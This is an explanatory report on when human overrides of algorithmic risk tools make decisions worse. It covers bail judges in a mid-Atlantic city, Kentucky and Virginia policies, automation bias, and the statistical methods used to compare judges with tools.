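# When human override makes AI-assisted decisions less ethical

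## What a human override is and how it can help or harm

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and armed forces use automated tools to advise them on whom to jail, whom to treat and what to attack. Most leave the final decision to a person, assuming that this makes the outcome more ethical. An override occurs when a person rejects the tool's advice. Overrides can help when the tool is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a US child welfare hotline where staff followed the tool less often when the displayed risk score was wrong, even though going against it required a supervisor's approval. They can also cause harm when the tool is right. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), their combat system had correctly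 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

### Forms and directions

In the most familiar form of override, a person reverses the tool's result. For example, a judge detains a defendant whose risk score favors release, or a clinician moves a young offender into a higher or lower risk category than the score indicates. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent et al., 2022) describes changing a young offender's risk category as a practice for exceptional cases.

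A person can also bypass an automated warning by going ahead without the check it requires, whether they saw the warning or only could have seen it. They may do this out of haste or habit rather than disagreement with the machine, but the effect is the same as a reversal, because the safeguard doesn't influence the decision.

The third form is a change to the tool's settings. A risk tool typically produces a probability, say 35%, and somebody has to set the threshold for high risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, points out that a lower threshold flags more people wrongly, a higher one misses more real cases, and no statistic can determine where to set it. Choosing the first threshold is part of designing the tool. Moving it later to get different answers is a powerful override because it alters every recommendation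 that follows. Staff who accept each recommendation may then still be carrying out one superior's override. Something like this may have happened in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Israel's use of the targeting system Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept.

A harsher override imposes more coercion or force than the tool advised, and a lenient override imposes less. In some institutions, nearly all overrides are harsher. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers a scored assessment that officials in Ontario use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The officials overrode it in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the person's risk level. Harshness alone does not make an override wrong, since it may well be right to detain a man who would have killed someone.

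### What "less ethical" can mean

People who call an override unethical may have quite different complaints in mind:

- It did more harm: someone died, fell ill or became a victim of crime who otherwise would not have.
- It produced more errors, such as detaining people who would have come to court.
- It treated like cases less equally, for instance by race.
- It used more force or coercion than the purpose required.
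- It broke the law.
- It left nobody answerable for the result.

A decision can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For example, a mistaken diagnosis that changes no treatment is an error but does no harm, and a lawful attack can kill many people.

Virginia's experience shows how preventing crime can conflict with limiting imprisonment. In 2003 the state introduced a risk score for sentencing, meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but judges often departed from it. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened had judges always followed the diversion advice. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the results, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. Overall, the judges' departures were therefore slightly better than the tool's advice at preventing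 crime, but more coercive. They were probably also worse for equal treatment, since they were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. Judging whether the departures were better or worse overall requires deciding how much imprisonment preventing a crime justifies. The legislature had partly answered that question, because its main aim was to imprison fewer low-risk people.

### Why people expect overrides to help, and why they can hurt

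Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out the problem in compact notation. Let Y be the outcome that matters, such as whether a defendant is arrested again. The tool predicts it from recorded facts X (age, charges, criminal history):

Ŷ_M = f(X)

A judge forms a prediction from more material:

Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

Here U is private information, facts that the judge has and the tool does not, such as a gang tattoo or a sign of remorse. The last term, ε, is noise, which includes fatigue, a defendant's manner, and anything else that influences the judge but does little to predict Y. The functions f and g represent how each side combines its information, and the human function is usually less consistent. An override improves the prediction only if U adds more accuracy than noise and inconsistency remove.

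Overrides can help when a person knows something relevant that the tool does not. A form with nine boxes cannot record everything relevant about someone, and past data cover unusual cases badly. Tools also break or become outdated. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that populations change faster than prediction rules do, and that medical risk assessments can stay fixed for decades although they lose their value within years. Even when a tool works properly, its scores are partly arbitrary. Lee and colleagues built two admissions models for a selective American university from the same features and slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. In an experiment covering 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly varied which model's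 score admissions officers saw, and found little evidence that a more favourable score raised an applicant's chance of admission. The officers seem to have kept the arbitrary differences between the models from affecting their decisions, but the experiment did not test whether they chose the right students.

The case against human override starts with ε. Experiments with written case descriptions have found judges susceptible to anchoring, hindsight bias and bias against members of other groups. Judges may also weigh fewer factors than they say they do. In one bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule using only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants. In research on real bail decisions, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate judges, not to predict crime, and it did better at reducing crime than the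 judges themselves. The model followed the judges' usual patterns without their inconsistency, so its better results suggest that noise worsened the judges' decisions more than private information improved them.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while a minority did better. They report what they call suggestive evidence that the judges who did better made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to highly salient events.

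### Meehl, simple formulas and the broken leg

Doubts about expert judgment are much older than AI. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would offend again after release. He scored 21 factors as 0 or 1 and added them up. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Recht reports Burgess's comparison of this formula with two prison psychiatrists. Among men judged unlikely to violate parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time and the formula 86%. Among those judged likely to violate it, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time and the formula 51%. The formula only matched or narrowly beat the better psychiatrist in each group, but it made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

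The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and about a dozen other comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and concluded that simple statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often better. Later work has mostly supported his conclusion. Recht reports a meta-analysis from 2000 covering 136 predictions, in which formulas were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46%, formulas and clinicians were roughly tied in 48%, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. In a second, from 2006, the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments about future offending and again found the tools significantly more accurate.

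Recht's explanation is that the contest favours the formula by construction. Suppose each person i receives a forecast p_i and has an outcome y_i of 0 or 1, and a scoring rule S penalises bad forecasts. The forecaster's grade is an average over all N people:

S_avg = (1/N) Σ S(p_i, y_i)

Now group together everyone with the same recorded data x, and let q_x be the share of that group whose outcome was 1. Each group's average penalty is

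q_x S(p, 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p, 0)

so the best forecast p depends on q_x and on nothing else about the individuals. If the penalty is squared error, the best forecast is q_x itself. When 30 of 100 people with identical records miss court, a forecast of 0.3 for each of them gives the lowest average error. Nobody knows q_x in advance, but past rates estimate it well for as long as the future resembles the past. A clinician with the same data and a different hunch will, on average, lose.

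The argument applies only to questions with a short list of possible answers, and it assumes that both sides have the same information. These conditions matter for overrides. Meehl himself supplied the standard exception. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. If the professor has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows about it should ignore the table.

People tend to forget that Meehl also said someone should count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. If their exceptions do worse than the table, he argued, the institution should stop allowing them. Criminal justice officials appear to see exceptions more often than they occur. In the Ontario study, risk levels that included officials' overrides generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted levels. Cohen et al. (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found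 no improvement in prediction from overrides in the US federal system, and Parent et al. cite earlier studies in which overrides made a youth assessment less accurate.

Even so, the tools are not very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to a research summary from Palo Alto University, an average of 41% of people rated high risk for violence went on to commit it. An official who overrides such a tool is often right to suspect an error, but it is hard to know which cases contain one.

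### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper on people who abandon algorithms after seeing them err. It also mentions a follow-up in which people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust it, even slightly. Professionals may therefore need some power to override a tool before they will use it at all. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, who are usually the people with the power to override.

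The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It has persisted with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on tissue samples, shows how this bias can cancel the benefit of AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample, medical experts changed their minds about whether the share exceeded 25%. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and led the expert to abandon a correct answer in the other 38. Time pressure made these errors more severe but barely changed how often they occurred.

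Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies in one experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 university-educated young civilians from nine countries. Each person classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then revise the answer. In the easier AI-advised trials, the civilians switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, the civilians 45.1% of the time and the cadets 44.4%, with no real difference between the groups.

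That second pair of figures probably overstates distrust of machines. The researchers counted any failure to switch as aversion, and they acknowledge that some people were simply confident in their first answer. Cadets also changed their answers about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI. Still, the training that seems to have protected cadets against bad advice did not visibly make them more likely to take good advice. Policy has concentrated on the danger of accepting bad advice. A political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 urges training against automation bias, and civilian laws requiring human oversight also reflect this concern.

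### What would have happened otherwise

Judging whether an override made things worse means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had followed the tool's advice, or if there had been no tool. Sometimes a later fact provides most of the answer. For example, a laboratory can establish what was in a tissue sample, and investigators can establish that an aircraft was an airliner. In courts and banks, the decision itself often prevents anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise.

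D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this difficulty while advising a small-loans company. Human officers had decided every past application. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment history showed who was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment history to check. This gap is called the selective labels problem. The paper that named it, *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses the example of bail, where a defendant can miss a court date only if a judge has released them.

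Mistakes are easier to see in lenient overrides than in harsh ones. When a judge releases someone the tool would have detained, any bad outcome is visible and may make the news. When a judge detains someone the tool would have released, that person cannot commit a crime outside jail, so the detention looks like a success whether or not it was needed. An institution that learns only from visible failures will therefore drift towards harshness.

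The Virginia simulation was based on the obvious assumption that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded data. This assumption is the main reason to treat its result as tentative. If judges detained people partly because of information that wasn't recorded, the two groups differ in ways the data don't capture. Researchers can learn more where courts randomly assign cases to stricter and more lenient judges, because the lenient judges' releases provide some evidence about how people the stricter judges would have detained behave. Any such test must also compare the tool's errors with the judge's when both release the same share of people.

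### Old tools and new ones

Much of the best evidence on overrides concerns tools that few engineers would now call AI. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail tool, adds up nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of advanced machine learning in criminal risk assessment, used by Pennsylvania's parole board. Organ waiting lists use ranking formulas, and the USS Vincennes carried a radar and weapons-control system from the 1980s.

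These cases are relevant because the person in them also has a machine's answer and some reason to doubt it, and must decide whether that reason is good enough. Simple tools are also easier to study, since anyone can recompute their recommendations for old cases.

These rates of success and failure may not hold for newer AI, though. Language models can now read the case notes and medical records that used to count as private information, which leaves the human less to add. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI tends to make plausible-looking errors, and they cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with variable ones. Better tools could therefore make overrides necessary less often, but also make it harder to recognise when one is needed.

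## Bail judges who overrode a risk score in a US city

In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues published an influential comparison between New York City bail judges and a machine-learning model. According to Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, the study found that such models could predict missed court dates better than the judges while reducing both jailing and racial disparities. The judges had decided without the model, so the study left open whether a judge who sees a tool's advice, and may reject it, does better than the tool alone.

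Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive a risk score in each case. They estimate that about 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and about 10% did better. They report the detailed results in their 2023 working paper and give the same percentages in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

### The city, the scores and the judges' report

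The city was one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk tool, in the mid-2000s. The study covers a version that judges used from October 2016 until the pandemic interrupted it in March 2020, a period with 37,855 usable cases and 62 judges. Under the law there, bail judges should release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Judges may not use bail to punish, and they may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct.

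The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both come from adding up points for factors such as age, past convictions, pending charges and probation status. The tool recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6. Otherwise it recommends release, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases.

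Judges see a short report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also contains private information, such as race, sex, address and a detailed description of the charges. A pretrial services officer can add warnings and, with a supervisor's approval, recommend an override. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. In one example, the defendant scored 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest, and the recommendation was release with in-person check-ins. The officer recommended an override, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness and the defendant's existing release on similar charges. The report also described the defendant as homeless. A judge reading it had to separate the facts that changed the risk from those that were only striking.

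The judges generally made their decisions from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Hearings this short are ordinary in American courts, where a pretrial hearing usually takes two to five minutes (Esthappan 2025, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*). Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. The researchers could therefore read most of what a judge had known when deciding.

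Judges detained 12% of the people the tool would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. The tool recommended release much more often than detention, so the two kinds of override were fairly close in number, with 3,784 harsher and 3,142 more lenient.

Some of the overrides counted as lenient may not have been intended that way. The researchers classified each case by whether the defendant got out of jail before trial, and 82% of the people released against the tool's advice got out by paying cash bail. A judge may have set a high amount expecting the defendant to stay in jail, and the family may then have found the money.

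### How the same-rate comparison works

Judges who release almost everyone will usually see more misconduct than judges who release only the safest half, even if both groups are equally good at recognising risk. Ranking judges by misconduct rates would therefore confuse skill with leniency. Angelova and colleagues avoid this by comparing misconduct at the same release rate, building on methods used by Kleinberg and his co-authors.

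Let Y* equal 1 for a defendant who would miss court or get arrested if released, and 0 for one who would not. Judge j's misconduct rate is the average of Y* among the people whom that judge releases:

M_j = E[Y* | judge j releases]

The tool computes a risk score a(X) from the recorded facts X. The researchers find the cutoff s(j) at which the tool would release the same share of defendants as judge j, and then take the average of Y* among everyone at or below that cutoff:

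M_s(j) = E[Y* | a(X) ≤ s(j)]

The effect of the judge's discretion is the difference:

ΔM = M_j − M_s(j)

A positive ΔM means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the tool's would have.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) offend or miss court. Of the 80 with the lowest risk scores, 14 (17.5%) would have done so. ΔM is then +2.5 percentage points. If 70 defendants are in both groups, the whole difference comes from the other ten in each. For example, 11 of the shared 70 might offend or miss court, along with five of the judge's other ten but only three of the tool's.

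A stricter judge might rank defendants exactly as the tool does but release only the 60 safest. If the tool recommends releasing 80, this judge overrides it 20 times. But a tool with a cutoff set to release 60 people would pick the same 60, so ΔM is zero. The comparison detects only disagreement about how defendants rank by risk, so it measures skill well but can make a judge who jails far too many people appear to do no harm.

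The ten defendants the tool chose are harder to assess because the judge detained them, so no one can observe what they would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem. To address it, the researchers use the way the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night, and judges rotate through its shifts. Among people arrested at the same place and time, which judge hears the case is close to random, so each judge in a given shift and period sees a similar mix of defendants. The researchers tested whether more lenient judges drew different kinds of people and found no clear sign of it, although the result was less reassuring for defendants with advice to detain.

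If one judge released every defendant with a score at or below some cutoff, those defendants' behaviour would reveal the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the kind of people whom stricter judges detain. Such a judge existed for some of the lower cutoffs. For the others, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate of the people released, drew a straight line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Their nine estimates of the misconduct rate, one per cutoff, rose from 11.5% if the tool released the safest 69% of defendants to 14.7% if it released everyone. They joined these estimates to get a value of M_s(j) for every judge.

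*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why this can work. The judge's identity acts as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the decision but is unrelated to the defendant's hidden characteristics. The method needs judges who differ systematically, as bail judges do. In this city, their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. In Harris County, Texas, Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases and found that judges agreed with their own earlier rulings 76% of the time, but with another judge's ruling only about 55% of the time.

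The 90% figure is an estimate for the whole group of judges. In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the tool. But some judges heard few cases, so luck could make them look better or worse than they were. Because the average judge did clearly worse than the tool, some of those who appeared to beat it had probably just been lucky, and correcting for this raises the share to 90%. The researchers warn that they generally cannot say with confidence how any one judge performed.

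### The judges released the wrong people

On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. The standard error is 0.5 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers estimate that automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences and saved society about $2.8 million a year.

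The same result appears even if the tool's cutoff isn't adjusted for each judge. If the judges had always followed the tool's advice, they would have released 84.5% of defendants, and an estimated 13.8% of those released would have offended or missed court. The judges actually released slightly fewer defendants, 83%, but 15.9% of those released offended or missed court.

The judges erred mainly in whom they chose to release, so making them more lenient or stricter across the board would not have fixed the problem. At a fixed release rate, detaining a safe person means releasing a riskier one. Of the people released against the tool's advice, 29% offended or missed court, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. Rough arithmetic from the study's averages suggests that only around one in ten of the people detained against its advice would have offended or missed court, though this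 estimate has a very wide margin of error. If it is even roughly right, the harsher overrides jailed people who were safer than most of those released, and the lenient overrides released people whom the tool had good reason to flag.

Angelova and colleagues also compare each judge's override decisions with a lottery that releases the same share of defendants. They estimate that 69% of judges had more misconduct than the lottery would have produced. This claim is much weaker than the comparison with the tool. The estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and it falls to 41% if the researchers drop their adjustment for shift and time, to 20% if they count only missed court dates, and to 14% if they look only at defendants facing felony charges. Dropping the adjustment is hard to defend, since different shifts may bring in different kinds of cases, but such a large change is still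 a reason for caution. Under the same three changes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 76% and 97%.

The researchers point out that if the city had released every defendant, the misconduct rate among those released would have been 14.7% instead of 15.9%. But because more people would have been free, the number who offended or missed court would have risen from about 5,000 to about 5,600 over the whole period. About 1,950 more people a year would also have avoided detention, which the researchers value at $58 million annually in earnings and government benefits.

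Most of these judges did worse than a simple points system. The researchers also built a more advanced model of the type that Kleinberg and colleagues had used, and 95% of judges did worse than that model, compared with 90% for the points system. The advanced model lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points on average, so most of the gain came from applying a crude rule consistently.

The 10% of judges who beat the tool are said to have beaten it on fairness as well as accuracy. To measure fairness, the researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool did, and judges in the more accurate group tended to have smaller gaps. But the link disappears when the researchers use each judge's estimated ΔM instead of sorting the judges into two groups, so the evidence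 that accuracy and fairness go together is weak. Lenient advice can also widen racial gaps if judges follow it unevenly, as Albright found in Kentucky.

### What separated stronger judges from weaker ones

To compare good and bad overriders, the researchers split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained the 43 judges who each had at least a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the tool, and the stronger group contained the other 19. Only 10% of the judges, or about six people, beat the tool, so the stronger group probably includes some who were about equal to it or slightly worse. As a group, the 19 still had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the 43 were 3.5 points above. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

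The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts it uses. To find out where the groups differed, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those recorded facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Influences beyond the recorded facts seem to have improved the stronger judges' decisions and worsened the weaker judges' decisions.

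Some of what judges add is bound to be useful. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that between 2% and 33% of each judge's decisions fitted no simple rule. In the sample of hearing records they read, each of these decisions came from an error in the data, charges in another county, or details missing from the database. A judge who notices that a criminal record is wrong ought to ignore a score based on it. The study did not measure whether the unusual decisions turned out well.

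In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges appear to have paid attention to the wrong details. At the same risk score, an out-of-state address lowered a defendant's chance of release by 9 percentage points with a weaker judge and 3 with a stronger one, although it was a weak predictor of misconduct. The weaker judges also gave too little weight to violent charges against adults and to the officer's list of aggravating factors, both of which did predict misconduct. These habits explain only a small part of the gap in performance. Most of it remained unexplained even after the researchers added the private information in the reports to their models, which suggests that the weaker judges' problem was more inconsistency than predictable error.

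The groups also differed in the conditions they set. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require cash bail, though the report they received had no information about the defendant's finances. If a judge misjudges what defendants can afford, cash bail may free a dangerous person who has savings and keep a harmless person who has none in jail. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim.

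If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the stronger judges owed some of their advantage to changing what defendants did after release, not only to better prediction. Judges who do this still add something valuable, but an institution might get the same benefit by following the tool on whom to release and letting the judge set the conditions.

The clearest sign of noise is how judges reacted to other people's crimes. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendants. Even so, release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' release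 rate down about 12 points by the second shift, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. The difference between the groups just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This reaction mostly affected people whom the tool rated safe enough to release. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people still released hardly changed, which gives no sign that the extra detentions caught riskier people, although that estimate is imprecise. These harsher overrides had a cause unrelated to the defendant, and they are the study's best evidence of overrides that were both harsh and pointless.

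Judges' performance did not clearly differ by experience, sex, race or party, or by whether they had a law degree or had worked as a prosecutor. Former police officers, however, were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, and their misconduct rates relative to the tool were about 2.5 points worse than other judges'. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* describes a related pattern in nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments. Judges there who had been police officers or prosecutors were about 4% more likely to order detention, and set cash bail about 32% higher on average. But the New York study measured harshness, and a harsh judge can still be good at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

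The researchers also asked judges how much various factors mattered in deciding whether to require cash bail. Weaker judges gave more importance to race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Only 28 of the 62 judges answered these questions, and people do not always know or admit what influences them, so the survey is best treated as supporting evidence for the court data.

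### How much depends on the missing outcomes

Without the near-random assignment of judges, the study could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of them did worse than the tool. The low figure assumes that every detained person would have offended or missed court if released, and the high figure assumes that none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the problem more generally. When judges know things that the algorithm does not, the data can narrow down the answer for some measures of error, but an exact answer requires a further assumption. The Virginia simulation, for example, assumed that released and detained people with the same records would behave alike.

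Angelova and colleagues assume that the pattern across judges continues in a straight line up to a release rate of 100%. If the people whom even lenient judges detain are much more dangerous than that line suggests, the analysis would overstate how well the tool performs. Two checks reduce this concern. When the researchers fitted a curve instead, the share of judges who do worse than the tool rose to 98%. They also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then assumed the best and the worst about everyone that judge detained, which gave a share between 87% and 90%.

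### Whether misconduct is the right yardstick

The study counts a missed court date and a new arrest as equal failures, though a judge might reasonably care more about violence. If only an arrest for a new violent crime counts as a failure, 94% of the judges still did worse than the tool. The figure is 91% when each kind of misconduct is weighted by its estimated cost to society.

A harder problem is that an arrest is not the same as a crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice (2026)* argues that a gap between what an algorithm measures and what the justice system wants to predict is a factual matter, separate from disagreements over values. In this city, the designers built the tool to predict arrests and missed court dates, and the researchers graded it on the same events. If police arrest some groups more readily for the same behaviour, the tool counts as accurate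 for predicting those extra arrests, and a judge who allowed for the difference would look less skilled.

The measure also leaves out the harm of detention. According to Inquest, people held even briefly are more likely to lose their housing, to have their children placed in foster care, and to plead guilty to charges they might otherwise contest. Detention can harm one defendant much more than another with the same risk of misconduct. The study would count it as a mistake if a judge released a single parent and detained someone who posed a slightly lower risk, even though the judge might be acting well.

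Angelova and colleagues reply that the law forbids bail judges from pursuing such aims, so a judge who does is still failing at the assigned task. They also checked whether the weak results came from judges favouring particular kinds of defendants. They grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool. This check would not reveal special treatment for parents or people with jobs. The legal argument also applies only to bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may weigh deterrence and retribution alongside risk, and at sentencing the law allows them to pursue several aims at once.

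Some evidence suggests that judges' own interests affect their overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. A judge's ability to predict misconduct is unlikely to change around an election, so some lenient overrides probably reflect how much risk the judge is willing to be blamed for. Misconduct rates changed little when the judges followed the tool more closely, which suggests that reducing lenient overrides alone does not bring the improvement predicted by the same-rate comparison. That comparison replaces the judge's whole ranking of defendants, including decisions to detain people whom the tool would release.

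## Officials who overrode lenient advice in Kentucky, Virginia and immigration detention

A policy change in Kentucky helps test whether fear of blame, which seems to influence bail judges before elections, also leads to harsher decisions. The change gave judges new advice but no new information about defendants.

### Kentucky's bail recommendation

By 2011, Kentucky's bail judges could already see whether a defendant was predicted to have a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June of that year, a new state policy recommended that judges not require low- or moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to get out of jail. Judges could still require it, but doing so now went against official advice. The policy made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants.

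Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to compare two theories. If judges use a tool only to predict what defendants will do, the recommendation should have changed nothing, since they already had the predictions. But if some of the blame falls on whoever wrote the recommendation when a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, judges should have become more lenient wherever the new advice applied.

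Let L be the share of cases in which judges set no money bail. Albright first compares how L changed in two groups:

effect = (L_after − L_before, low and moderate risk) − (L_after − L_before, high risk)

Subtracting the change among high-risk defendants removes the effect of anything that made judges more or less lenient towards everyone. But the two groups differ in many ways, so Albright also makes the comparison using only defendants close to the cut-off. A defendant with the highest moderate score is much like one with the lowest high score, but the lenient advice covers only the first. The risk label also changes at the cut-off, as it did before the policy, so Albright takes the gap in leniency across the cut-off after June 2011 and subtracts the gap from before the policy. If the gap had grown from 5 percentage points to 15, for example, the estimated effect would be 10 points.

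Lenient decisions rose by about 50% among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 40% near the cut-off. The recommendation caused only part of this rise, because the policy also told judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright examined the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the advice does not, and the results implied that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a rise of 30–40% near the cut-off to the recommendation. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although judges could already see that these people were low risk.

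These are large effects for advice that contained no new information about the defendant. They fit the theory that judges had been setting money bail partly to protect themselves, but they don't prove it. Some judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk the public should bear.

Even so, most of the lenient advice probably had no effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) put the increase at 10 to 15 percentage points. If that was a rise of about half, judges went from lenient decisions in 20–30% of these cases to 30–45%, so they still overrode the advice more often than they followed it.

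The 2024 version also found that the advice helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores. Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation, perhaps because they felt it gave them less political protection. This can widen a racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose one judge hears 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants and follows the advice 60% of the time, while another hears 50 of each and follows it 30% of the time. Then 49% of the white defendants avoid money bail, but only 35% of the Black defendants do. The racial result no longer appears in the abstract or introduction of the 2025 version, so it deserves less confidence than the main finding.

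Megan Stevenson, the first to study the Kentucky policy, found that its early effect faded. Albright's results are compatible with this, since they average over 2011 to 2013. Such fading seems to be common. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) concludes from earlier research that pretrial risk tools often do little to reduce jailing, and that any reduction shrinks over time, sometimes within months. An evaluation that ends after the first year may therefore measure a change that judges are already undoing.

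### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia's sentencing score recommends diversion for some low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies, all of whom the state's guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, reports from Stevenson and Doleac's study that judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion but only 27% of those against it. By contrast, the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected advice to detain much more often than advice to release. The difference may reflect what judges regarded as normal. Most bail hearings in the city ended in release, whereas Virginia judges who refused diversion were returning to the sentence the guidelines recommended.

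Stevenson and Doleac found that after the tool was introduced, people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so being young raises the risk score substantially. Judges still tended to be lenient with young defendants, even those the tool scored as high risk. These overrides look like mistakes if judged only as predictions, but sentencing also depends on blame, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for lighter punishment.

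A simple model shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose a judge bases the sentence S on the risk R of reoffending and the blame B that the person deserves:

S = aR + bB

The weights a and b represent how much the judge cares about risk and blame. A 20-year-old might rate 8 out of 10 for risk and 4 for blame, and a 45-year-old 4 for risk and 8 for blame. A judge who weighs risk and blame equally would give both the same sentence, while a tool that estimates only risk would rank the 20-year-old as a much better candidate for prison. If researchers evaluate the sentences by reoffending alone, they will mistake the judge's mercy for poor prediction. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors for this reason.

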